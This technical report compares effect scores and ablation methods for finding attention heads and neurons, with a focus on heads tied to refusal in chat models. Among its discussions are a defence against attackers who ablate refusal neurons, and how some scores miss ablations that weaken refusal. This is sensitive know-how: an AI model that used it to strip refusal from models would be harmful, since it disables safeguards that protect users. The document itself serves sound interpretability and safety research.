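All five divergence scores rank head A first, although altering it has no effect on whether the model refuses. A researcher using them to find safety-relevant heads would start with the wrong one. The ranking is accurate, since altering A changes the output more than altering B or C does, but the scores measure any change in the output rather than changes in refusal specifically.

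The scores also have no sign, so they don't show that refusal weakened in B and strengthened in C. If the model had started with B's distribution and altering a head had produced the original one, refusal would have risen by 0.36, but Jensen-Shannon, total variation and Hellinger would have given the same values. KL would have changed from 0.36 to 0.64 nats, but that change doesn't indicate whether refusal rose or fell.

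Head C shows how much forward KL can depend on a single token. "Sure" contributes 0.24 nats, more than the total of 0.20, because the other tokens' contributions add up to slightly less than zero. If altering C had lowered the probability of "Sure" to one in a hundred million, forward KL would have been 0.57 nats and C would have ranked above B. Jensen-Shannon would have stayed at about 0.014, total variation at 0.042 and the change in refusal at +0.04. The altered model, already very unlikely to say "Sure", would have become even less likely to say it, with no practical consequence.

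Wasserstein distance can move head A out of first place, but only if the researcher specifies that the two refusal openings, "I" and "Sorry", are nearly the same. With a distance of 0.1 between them and 1 between all other pairs, heads A, B and C score 0.065, 0.36 and 0.040, so B ranks first. The score still has no sign, so it does not show the direction of the change.

### What a small KL guarantees

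Pinsker's inequality connects KL with total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)}$$

A small KL implies a small total variation distance, which limits the change in the probability of any set of tokens. A small KL therefore guarantees that the probability of a refusal opening has barely changed, even if the researcher doesn't know which tokens begin refusals. This holds for both directions of KL, because total variation is symmetric.

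Because of the square root in Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.02 nats still allows the refusal probability to change by as much as 10 percentage points. To guarantee a change of no more than 1 point, forward or reverse KL must be at most 0.0002 nats. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and excludes nothing. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, gives a tighter limit above 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018).

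A large KL does not guarantee a large change either. For head C, Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation of up to 0.32, but the actual value is 0.042. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (2012) notes that total variation gives no general upper bound on KL. Moving a tiny amount of probability can produce an arbitrarily large KL if it leaves some token with almost none. The paper cites a bound that holds under certain conditions, but it involves the logarithm of the smallest probability in $Q$. With a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, that probability is usually tiny, so the bound is very loose.

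Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't have this problem. Rewritten in terms of total variation as defined above, a result in *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \mathrm{JSD} \le \mathrm{TV}\,\ln 2$$

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence bound each other, so a small total variation always means a small Jensen-Shannon divergence. For head C, a total variation of 0.042 means Jensen-Shannon can't exceed 0.029 nats, however close to zero the probability of "Sure" gets.

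Pinsker's inequality limits changes only in the distribution that a researcher has scored, so a score for a single token doesn't limit changes later in the response. If altering a head adds an average of 0.01 nats of KL at each of 100 tokens, the KL between the distributions over whole responses is 1 nat. The inequality then allows the probability of any outcome, including harmful compliance, to change by up to 71 percentage points. Averaging over prompts can also hide large changes, because a mean KL of 0.01 nats could come from a tiny change on every prompt or from a change of 1 nat on one prompt in a hundred.

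Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, use Pinsker's inequality in an argument about safety. Their method fine-tunes a chat model to keep refusing even if an attacker disables the neurons most involved in refusal. During training they ablate those neurons and penalise $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{abl}}\,\Vert\,P)$, which this report calls the reverse direction. They chose a divergence to preserve the whole distribution, "not just the refusal token".

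Their theorem gives a condition under which training lowers an upper bound on the attack success rate. Let $s$ be the number of safety neurons in a layer, $\alpha$ the chance that an attacker can exploit any one of them, and $\rho$ the share that the ablation covers. The average KL must then be no greater than

$$\tfrac12\left[(1-\alpha)^{(1-\rho)s} - (1-\alpha)^{s}\right]^2$$

If there are ten neurons, each has a 10% chance of being exploitable, and the defence covers half of them, the attacker's chance of finding an exploitable neuron falls from 65% to 41%. To meet the condition, the KL must then be at most 0.029 nats, so that the change in output can't cancel this gain. The proof assumes that each neuron is exploitable independently of the others, which is doubtful for neurons that work together. It also shows only that the defence lowers a theoretical upper bound on the attack success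 rate, and the actual rate could be well below that bound with or without the defence.

### The case for KL in circuit searches

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* makes the best-known case for KL over logit difference. Its algorithm, ACDC, starts with the full network $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the value passing through with the value from a corrupted prompt. If $H$ is the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ the circuit without that connection, ACDC removes the connection for good when

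$$\mathrm{KL}(G\,\Vert\,H_{\text{new}}) - \mathrm{KL}(G\,\Vert\,H) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold set by the researcher. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

KL suits this rule because it is never negative and equals zero when the circuit exactly reproduces the model's output. Minimising KL therefore means matching the model, whereas maximising logit difference can favour a circuit whose logit difference is larger than the full model's. KL also doesn't require researchers to choose answer tokens, so they can use it for any next-token prediction task.

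The paper compared the metrics by checking how well three search methods recovered circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Besides ACDC, it tested Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components to keep, and HISP, which ranks components using gradients. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for individual connections, where 1 means perfect agreement with the earlier circuit. In each cell, the first number is for KL and the second is for the task's own metric. That metric was a logit difference for the indirect-object and Python documentation tasks, and a probability difference for the date-range ("greater-than") task.

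| Search method | Indirect object | Greater-than | Python documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 / 0.589 | 0.853 / 0.461 | 0.982 / 0.972 |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.823 / 0.707 | 0.806 / 0.812 | 0.937 / 0.942 |
| HISP | 0.789 / 0.836 | 0.693 / 0.706 | 0.805 / 0.821 |

KL greatly improves ACDC on two of the three tasks. HISP does slightly better with the task's own metric on all three, and Subnetwork Probing does so on two. KL's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how ACDC decides what to remove.

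The earlier circuits are also an imperfect standard because, according to the paper, they probably include unnecessary connections and leave out important ones. On the indirect-object task, ACDC never recovered the negative heads when it used logit difference, and with KL it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Removing a harmful head can change the KL, but ACDC recovers the head only if the change exceeds the threshold.

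The main objection to KL is that it also counts changes irrelevant to the task, such as the effect of a head that supports "Mary" and "John" equally. Suppose the two names start at probabilities of 0.49 and 0.014, and altering the head halves both while the probabilities of all other tokens rise proportionally. Forward KL is then about 0.15 nats, but the logit difference doesn't change.

A compromise is to add the probabilities of equivalent tokens before computing the divergence. If the researcher merges "I" and "Sorry" in the refusal example, head A's forward KL drops from 1.09 to 0, while B's and C's stay at 0.36 and 0.20. This keeps the irrelevant change in wording out of the score, but the researcher again has to choose tokens, and the score still doesn't distinguish B's weakening of refusal from C's strengthening of it.

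### The case for Jensen-Shannon divergence

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use Jensen-Shannon divergence for a related problem. A model answers a question using retrieved documents, and they want to know which sentence in the documents it relied on. Their method, ARC-JSD, has four steps:

1. The model generates a response using all the retrieved text.
2. The researchers delete one sentence from the text and run the model on the same response, recording the probabilities at each token.
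3. They compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions with and without the sentence at each response token, and add up the results.
4. They repeat this for every sentence and select the one with the highest total.

For example, when one model answered "A mosquito has two wings", the word "two" contributed most to the score of the sentence that mentioned a pair of wings.

ARC-JSD was tested on three question-answering datasets with four models from the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On the hardest dataset, MuSiQue, the retrieved text averaged 94 sentences. ARC-JSD identified the correct sentence more often than existing methods, improving accuracy by about 10.7% on average. This comparison tests the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the choice of divergence.

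For that, Li and colleagues replaced Jensen-Shannon with four alternatives and kept the rest of the method. Across the three datasets, they report that Jensen-Shannon gave the best balance of accuracy and computing cost. Their explanations for the others' weaknesses are:

- KL can become extremely large when deleting a sentence leaves a token with almost no probability, and the ranking of sentences can depend on its direction. A few such tokens can dominate a total.
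- Total variation measures how much probability moved but not whether it moved between leading candidates or unlikely ones.
- Wasserstein distance requires a distance between tokens. Spelling puts "Paris" closer to "Party" than to "Lyon", while distances based on token vectors depend on which vectors the researcher uses. The full calculation is also expensive. For Qwen2's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, a table of all pairwise distances would have 23 billion entries.
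- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires a similarity score $K_{ij}$ for every pair of tokens. Its square is $(P-Q)^\top K (P-Q)$, so the ranking depends on how the researcher defines similarity. If each token is similar only to itself, MMD is just the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities.

The objections to KL and Wasserstein are consistent with the three-head example, but the objection to total variation also applies to Jensen-Shannon. Li and colleagues illustrate that objection with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. Moving 0.05 from the third token to the second leaves the first most likely, while moving 0.05 from the first to the second makes the second most likely. Total variation is 0.05 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model's top answer changed.

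Jensen-Shannon divergence does worse on this example. It is 0.0180 nats for the harmless change, about 14 times higher than the 0.0013 nats for the change that flips the answer. This happens because removing all of a rare token's probability changes that probability by a much larger factor than moving 0.05 between two common tokens. The logit difference between the first two tokens works better here. It falls from 0.19 to 0.08 in the harmless case and to −0.02 when the answer flips.

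Jensen-Shannon scores have a common scale only for single tokens, each of which can score at most 1 bit. ARC-JSD adds up the token scores, so long responses can reach higher totals than short ones. In one published example, the top sentence scores 41.86 for the response "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre". The formula can't produce a total that high from so few tokens, so the published scores were presumably scaled further.

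In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to conflicts between instructions. They delete the system prompt or the user's messages and measure how far the next-token distribution moves. They prefer Jensen-Shannon divergence partly because neither distribution is the natural reference when text is deleted. When a researcher alters a component, though, the original model is an obvious reference, so the asymmetry of KL is less of a drawback. The choice of direction then depends on whether tokens that lose probability matter more than tokens that gain it.

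They also argue that when the Jensen-Shannon divergence is small, even the best possible classifier could hardly tell which distribution a token came from. With equal numbers of tokens from each, that classifier's error rate is $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$, which is close to 1/2 when the total variation (TV) is small. Liu and colleagues are more cautious about large values. Deleting part of a prompt also changes its length and the positions of the remaining tokens, so a large divergence doesn't by itself prove that the model was following the deleted instruction.

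Li and colleagues also use Jensen-Shannon to rank attention heads, but unlike the effect scores discussed so far, their score involves deleting a sentence from the text rather than altering a head. They compute each head's output with the full text and again without the most relevant sentence. They then turn both outputs into token probabilities with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an internal vector, and compare the two distributions.

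A high score therefore means that the sentence changes what the head writes, but not necessarily that the head changes the model's answer, since later components may not use its output or may counteract it. The normalisation also removes most of the information about the output's size, so a head with a very small output can score as high as one with a large output.

To check the ranking, Li and colleagues masked the ten highest-scoring heads and measured how much the model's output changed. The average Jensen-Shannon score was 2.23 ± 0.12, compared with 1.53 ± 0.76 for ten random heads, though the two ranges overlap. They also ablated every head and MLP layer of the smallest Qwen2 model one at a time, and found that ablating higher-scoring components tended to cause larger drops in the model's accuracy at identifying the right sentence.

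## Scores that compare internal representations

The scores described so far use the model's output. Researchers can also compare activations, the vectors inside the network, before and after they alter a component. This comparison needs only one run per prompt, even when the behaviour is a long response such as a refusal, but researchers have to show that a change in the activations affects what the model does.

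To compare these scores, suppose a model's activations have only two coordinates. The first determines how strongly the model refuses, and the second encodes something unrelated, such as how formal the request is. On three harmful requests, the activations are (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1). Altering a component halves the first coordinate every time, giving (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1), so the model refuses less strongly on all three.

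### Distance, cosine and projection

If $a$ is an activation before the alteration and $a'$ the same activation afterwards, the two simplest scores are

$$\text{distance} = \lVert a' - a\rVert, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{a\cdot a'}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a'\rVert}$$

Distance detects any change, and in the example it is 2 on every request. Cosine similarity detects only changes in direction, so it is 0.98 on the first and third requests but exactly 1 on the second, as it would be if nothing had changed.

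Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, which is sometimes appropriate. The model normalises its final vector before computing the logits, so doubling that vector leaves the output almost unchanged, even though the distance between the original and doubled vectors is large. Length matters more in earlier layers, because later components add their outputs to the vector, and those outputs change its direction less when it is longer.

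Neither score distinguishes the refusal coordinate from the other one. A projection score does, by measuring the change along a chosen direction $v$ of length 1:

$$\Delta_v = a'\cdot v - a\cdot v$$

With $v = (1, 0)$, the score is −2 on every request. The minus sign means that refusal weakened. In a real model, $v$ could be the refusal direction, which is the direction along which refused and answered requests differ.

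Researchers have to find that direction first, and a single one may not be enough. A forum post, *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms*, reports that the best single refusal vector reached a compliance score of about 91% in a small Qwen model but only 21% in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where the vectors from different layers didn't converge on a common direction. In such a model, a projection onto one direction could miss much of the change.

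One remedy is to project onto a subspace spanned by several directions. *SafeRoPE* (2026), which studies unsafe content in an image generator, scores a vector $q$ inside an attention head by $\lVert Pq\rVert^2/\lVert q\rVert^2$, where $P$ projects onto an "unsafe" subspace. The score is 1 if the vector lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. Because the score is a share of the vector's squared length, it can stay the same even when the part of the vector inside the subspace shrinks. In the refusal example, if the subspace is the first coordinate, halving that coordinate lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.80 on the first and third requests but leaves it at 1 on the second. Reversing the vector doesn't change the score either, so (−4, 0) also scores 1.

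### The angle score step by step

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, score heads without choosing a direction at all. For a single harmful request, their Safety Head Important Score (Ships) is the KL divergence between the original model's output distribution and the ablated model's. For a whole set of requests, they compare activations instead:

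1. They run the model on $n$ harmful requests and collect one activation per request from the residual stream at the top layer. Stacked as rows, these form a matrix $M$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the length of an activation.
2. They compute the singular value decomposition $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular directions in activation space. The columns of $U$, the left singular vectors, give the relative position of each request along those directions. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, the singular values, give the overall size of each pattern, largest first.
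3. They ablate one head and repeat both steps to obtain a second set of left singular vectors, $U'$.
4. They keep the first $r$ columns of each set, $U_r$ and $U'_r$, and compute the overlap matrix $U_r^\top U'_r$. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$ lie between 0 and 1.
5. They turn each of these values into an angle and add up the angles:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \arccos \sigma_i\big(U_r^\top U'_r\big)$$

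The angles are the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. For example, two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space share a line, so their first principal angle is 0 and their second is the angle between the planes. The score ranges from 0 to $r$ times 90 degrees.

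The printed formula uses $r$ for both the number of columns and the running index, so one could read it as comparing the first column, then the first two columns, and so on, taking one angle each time. The version above better fits the accompanying instructions to extract the first $r$ columns and then calculate the angles.

The score also depends on which side of the decomposition it uses. Zhou and colleagues give $U$ one row per request, so its columns are patterns across requests. But they describe $U$ as representing key features of the representation space, which would fit $V$ better, or $U$ if each request were a column of $M$. Anyone reusing the score should check the released code to see which side produced the published rankings.

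The later paper *SafeSeek* (2026) uses the name Ships for a different formula, which averages the fall in the probability of a refusal and counts any rise as zero. In the earlier example of three heads and one refusal, head A changed only the wording, so it would score 1.09 nats under the original single-request formula and 0 under this one.

### What the angle score can and cannot detect

Suppose an alteration applies the same rotation $R$ to every activation. The new matrix is $MR = U\Sigma(R^\top V)^\top$, which has the same left singular vectors as $M$. The angle score is therefore zero for every $r$, however large the rotation.

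A score that is unaffected by rotating the activations is useful for comparing two separately trained models, because each model's coordinates are largely arbitrary. This invariance is a drawback in an ablation experiment, where the rest of the network stays the same. Because the unembedding matrix doesn't rotate with the final activations, rotating them can change the output completely without changing the score.

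Halving the refusal coordinate is not a rotation, but the score misses it too. The columns of $M$ in the example are (4, 4, 4) and (1, 0, −1). They are perpendicular, so the left singular vectors are simply the same columns scaled to length 1:

$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(1,1,1), \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,0,-1)$$

The singular values are 6.9 and 1.4. Halving the first column lowers the larger singular value to 3.5 but leaves both singular vectors unchanged. The overlap matrix is therefore the identity, so both angles are zero.

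Suppose a different alteration leaves the first column unchanged and changes the second to (1, −2, 1). The second left singular vector becomes $(1,-2,1)/\sqrt6$, which is perpendicular to the old $u_2$. The singular values of the overlap matrix are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0 and 90 degrees. At $r = 2$, this alteration scores 90 degrees even though it doesn't affect refusal.

The table adds two more alterations and gives the average of each simpler score over the three requests.

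| Alteration | Distance | Cosine | Change in refusal coordinate | Angle score ($r = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the first coordinate on every request | 2.00 | 0.98 | −2 | 0° |
| Change the second column to (1, −2, 1) | 1.33 | 0.93 | 0 | 90° |
| Rotate every activation by 90° anticlockwise | 5.77 | 0.00 | −4 | 0° |
| Lower the first coordinate from 4 to 1 on the second request only | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1 | 25° |

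The angle score is zero for the two alterations that weaken refusal most. This score is higher when one request loses most of its refusal coordinate than when all three lose half, because only the uneven loss changes how the requests are arranged relative to each other. The projection score ranks the alterations by their effect on refusal, but this is guaranteed because one known coordinate controls refusal in this example.

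This weakness matters for safety because Zhou and colleagues' matrix contains only harmful requests. A well-trained chat model refuses nearly all of them, so refusal probably contributes a similar amount to every row, like the first coordinate in the example. An ablation that reduced this contribution equally on every request would barely change the score.

Using the right singular vectors at $r = 1$ would detect the rotation but still miss the halving, because the halving changes the singular values, which both versions discard. *Compact but Moving* (2026), a study of world models (networks that predict how an environment will develop), uses right singular vectors and states that its comparison ignores the size of the singular values.

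The choice of $r$ can also produce sudden jumps. At $r = 1$, an alteration can shrink the first coordinate from 4 to just above 0.82 on every request without changing the score. Just below 0.82, the refusal pattern becomes smaller than the other pattern, and the score jumps to 90 degrees. If $r$ equals the number of requests, both subspaces fill the whole space and every ablation scores zero. If an alteration removes the refusal coordinate, $M$ has only one non-zero singular value, and the second left singular vector depends on the software.

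Real ablations rarely affect all requests identically, so the score may work better than these examples suggest. When Zhou and colleagues ablated the head it ranked highest, the attack success rate rose sharply. Computing the score also takes only about 6 GPU-hours for Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with their estimate of about 850 for methods that generate full responses. The score can therefore serve as a first filter, but a low score is weak evidence that a head has nothing to do with refusal. Computing a projection from the same stored activations takes almost no extra compute and would detect some of the changes that the angles miss.

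Researchers also combine principal angles in other ways. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) uses only the cosine of the largest angle, while *Compact but Moving* averages the squared cosines. The choice can affect which of two alterations scores as the larger change. Suppose that one alteration tilts ten directions by 10 degrees each, and another tilts one direction by 90 degrees and leaves the other nine unchanged. The first has the larger sum of angles (100 degrees compared with 90), but the second has the larger loss in summed squared cosines (1 compared with 0.30), because small tilts barely change a squared cosine.

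### Overlap between two heads' weights

Principal angles can also compare two heads. This can suggest which heads might work together and are worth altering as a group. The comparison doesn't produce an effect score, because it doesn't alter either head or measure a change in behaviour.

Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score for this purpose. The product of an earlier head's weight matrix and a later head's indicates how much of the first head's output the second can pick up. For a matrix $B$ from the earlier head and $A$ from the later one, the score is

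$$\mathrm{CS}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert AB\rVert_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that this score is dominated by the directions with the largest weights. They propose comparing only the subspaces that the weights span. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of it. Each head also reads from three such subspaces, through its query, key and value weights. The projection kernel adds up the squared cosines of the $m$ principal angles between two subspaces:

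$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2$$

Here $U$ and $U'$ contain perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The kernel is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and $m$ for identical ones. If the subspaces share some directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals the number of shared directions.

A small example shows how the two scores differ. An earlier head writes along two perpendicular directions, with strength 10 on the first and 1 on the second. Two later heads each read two directions with equal strength. One reads the first direction and a third that is perpendicular to both, and the other reads the second and third. The projection kernel is 1 for both pairs of earlier and later heads, because each pair shares one direction. The composition score is 0.70 for the pair that shares the strong direction and 0.07 for the other.

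Which score is better depends on whether large weights mean large signals. If the earlier head actually sends ten times as much along its first direction, the composition score captures something the kernel discards. However, the size of a signal also depends on the activations that the weights multiply. Yamagiwa and colleagues find that the composition score changes substantially after a common preprocessing step that simplifies the weights. To compare one head's output with another's query, the kernel uses only the output and query weights, while the composition score also uses the first head's value weights and the second head's key weights.

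In GPT-2 small, the two scores agree closely over all pairs of heads, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this fall is expected, because selecting pairs that rank high on at least one of two scores lowers the correlation between them. Even so, the two scores give quite different lists of top pairs.

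To test which list is more useful, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked 9,504 pairs of heads and checked how well the top of each ranking picked out 36 heads with known roles, mostly from the indirect-object circuit. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a random ranking would score roughly 0.25 because 36 of the 144 heads count as correct. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. But for pairs linking one head's output to another's value weights, a method based on matching the matrices' shapes scored 0.428 and the kernel 0.289. The kernel also beat the composition score on average in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

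The kernel also led to a new finding about head 7 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. This head overlapped strongly with many earlier and later heads, and a follow-up check showed that it attends mainly to its own position. But the kernel gave low values to some connections that Wang and colleagues had found with interventions, which run from heads that detect a repeated name to the keys of heads that steer the model away from it. A low overlap therefore doesn't rule out an effect on behaviour.

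Raw values also need a baseline. Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula for random subspaces gives an average kernel of 5.3 in GPT-2 small, with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a value of 5 out of 64 indicates no special relationship. They warn against using this baseline for strict significance tests, because the spread of the kernels they measured differed noticeably from the formula's prediction, even for the pairing closest to random.

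All three models have fewer than a billion parameters. Many larger models share key and value weights between heads, so some comparisons between heads are uninformative because the subspaces are identical. A head may also be the wrong unit to compare. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into simple parts and found that the parts in attention layers typically spanned several heads.

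### Attention patterns and the first token

Researchers can compare where heads attend instead of comparing their learned weights. A head's attention weights at one position, called an attention row, add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. Researchers can compare two rows with cosine similarity or Jensen-Shannon divergence.

In trained models, most of the attention weight usually falls on one token, called an attention sink, which is typically the first. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, point out that papers rarely report whether they keep this token or drop it and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. Across ten models from five families, this choice changed 17–47% of judgements about which of two heads was more similar to a third.

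The paper's worked example has three heads and three tokens, and the first token is the sink. Head P has weights (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), Q has (0.70, 0.24, 0.06) and R has (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). P and Q split their attention outside the sink in the same 4:1 ratio. P and R have the same weight on the sink, but their weights on the other two tokens are swapped.

| Score | P and Q, sink kept | P and R, sink kept | P and Q, sink dropped | P and R, sink dropped |
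|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.969 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| Jensen-Shannon (nats) | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.259 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Aitchison distance | 1.10 | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |

By the first three scores, P is more similar to R if the researcher keeps the sink and to Q if the researcher drops it. A strong sink also narrows the range of the scores. If every head gives the sink at least 80% of its attention, all cosine similarities exceed 0.94 and all Jensen-Shannon divergences are below 0.14 nats, even between heads that otherwise attend to entirely different tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, the sink receives 84% of the attention on average.

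The Aitchison distance compares ratios between weights. It divides each weight by the geometric mean of its row, takes the logarithm, and computes the Euclidean distance between the results. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that its square is the sum of two parts, one for the difference in sink weight and one for the difference in how the heads divide the remaining weight. The distance between P and Q comes entirely from the sink, and the distance between P and R comes entirely from the other tokens.

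Keeping or dropping the sink can still change whether P is closer to Q or R under the combined Aitchison distance. If P and R gave the sink more than about 96% of their attention and Q stayed the same, P would be closer to R with the sink and closer to Q without it. Reporting the two parts separately avoids this. Logarithms also magnify changes in tiny weights, much as forward KL does, so a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand counts about as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5. Papamichalis and Ruane replace zeros with one in a million and report how sensitive their results are to that value.

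Dropping the sink isn't always right either. A head that gives the sink 99% of its attention takes far less from the other tokens than one that gives it 50%, even if both divide the remainder in the same way. The same choice arises when researchers ablate one component and measure the change in a later head's attention row. If the ablation moves attention between the sink and the other tokens without changing how the remainder is divided, the score is positive with the sink kept and zero with it dropped.

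Papamichalis and Ruane also used these metrics to choose which heads to remove, and this does test the metrics against the model's predictions. Every metric failed on some of the ten models. Choosing heads by the wrong part of the distance could increase perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, more than a hundredfold. They had also fixed a rule in advance for predicting which metric would work on new models. In three tests, the rule was right once, wrong once and made no prediction once.

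## How the way of altering a component changes its score

An effect score depends on both the metric and the value that a researcher substitutes for the component's output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how often Pythia 2.8B picks the right sport, out of three, for a famous athlete. Replacing activations throughout the model with averages removes the athlete's identity, and the model was then right about 33% of the time, the same as random guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport also supplies a wrong answer, and the model was then right 0% of the time.

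### What each replacement removes

It helps to split a head's output on a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies from prompt to prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation measure different things. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Resample ablation replaces $\delta(x)$ with its value on another prompt. The table adds three alterations discussed below.

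| Alteration | What it removes | What it leaves or adds | How unusual the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Average and variation | Nothing from the head | Often very unusual |
| Mean | Variation | The average | Usually closer to normal |
| Resample | This prompt's variation | The average and another prompt's variation | A normal value, but it may conflict with other components |
| Optimal constant | Variation | The constant that does least damage | Depends on the constant |
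| Replaced tokens | What differs between two matched prompts | What the prompts share, and the other prompt's details | Usually close to normal |
| Gaussian noise on the input | Some information about the noised tokens | Traces of those tokens and random distortion | Often very unusual |

The score under mean ablation also depends on the reference set used to compute the mean. The correct next word in every indirect-object prompt is a name, so an average over these prompts preserves the signal that a name comes next, while an average over general text would mostly lose it. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for a circuit that includes predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation for one that only determines which name.

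In one informal forum experiment, zero and mean ablation had opposite effects. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that are each active on few inputs, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Zeroing one head cut a feature that responds to repeated words by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its average raised the feature by 7%. Perhaps the head's average output supports the feature, or perhaps the feature reacted to an output of zero, which the model doesn't normally encounter. This single case doesn't show how common such reversals are.

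The two methods can also give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school maths problems caused a drop of 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. Ablating five random heads caused a drop of only about 6%.

*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation it tried often separated groups of heads poorly. Clearer separation doesn't make zero ablation more accurate, and the paper treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are completely removed. Checking the same heads with mean ablation takes little compute. If the effect disappears under mean ablation, it came from removing the heads' average output or from creating an unusual activation, not from losing information about the particular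 prompt.

A coding mistake can also leave a head partly in place. Heads produce separate outputs, which a projection matrix then mixes. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that code attached to the whole attention block often zeroes "head $h$" after this mixing, when every channel contains contributions from all heads. Researchers can catch the mistake by checking that the block's output changes by exactly the head's own contribution. The paper also compares heads with matched controls. The five heads with the largest effects on one part of the data had a larger average effect on the held-out part than expected from either set of 1,000 control draws ($p = 0.001$ for each).

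### Deletion, spoofing and optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can damage the output. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

Suppose a model chooses between two labels with complete certainty and relies entirely on one component to do so. If an ablation only deletes the component's information, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, and the forward KL from its original output is 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead inserts the component's output from a prompt with the other label, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the KL is infinite, even though the component carried the same information in both cases.

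Spoofing can occur even when each activation looks normal on its own. Li and Janson point out that components' outputs are usually so closely related that changing almost any one of them creates a combination the model has never produced. Some unusual combinations are harmless because later components treat the old and new values the same way, and a normal combination can still represent the wrong prompt.

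To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component $A$ with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(M(x)\,\Vert\,M(x \mid A \leftarrow a)\big)$$

The value $a^*$ is the constant replacement with the lowest expected loss. It is found by starting from the component's average output and adjusting it by gradient descent. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can score lower than $a^*$, because a random replacement's expected loss is the average loss of the values it draws, and an average can't be lower than the minimum.

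The comparison of methods covers all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. In the table, "matched prompts" means that the component's replacement output comes from the same sentence with different names.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Matched prompts | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect (KL) | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal effect as a share of this one, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
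| Rank correlation with matched prompts | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

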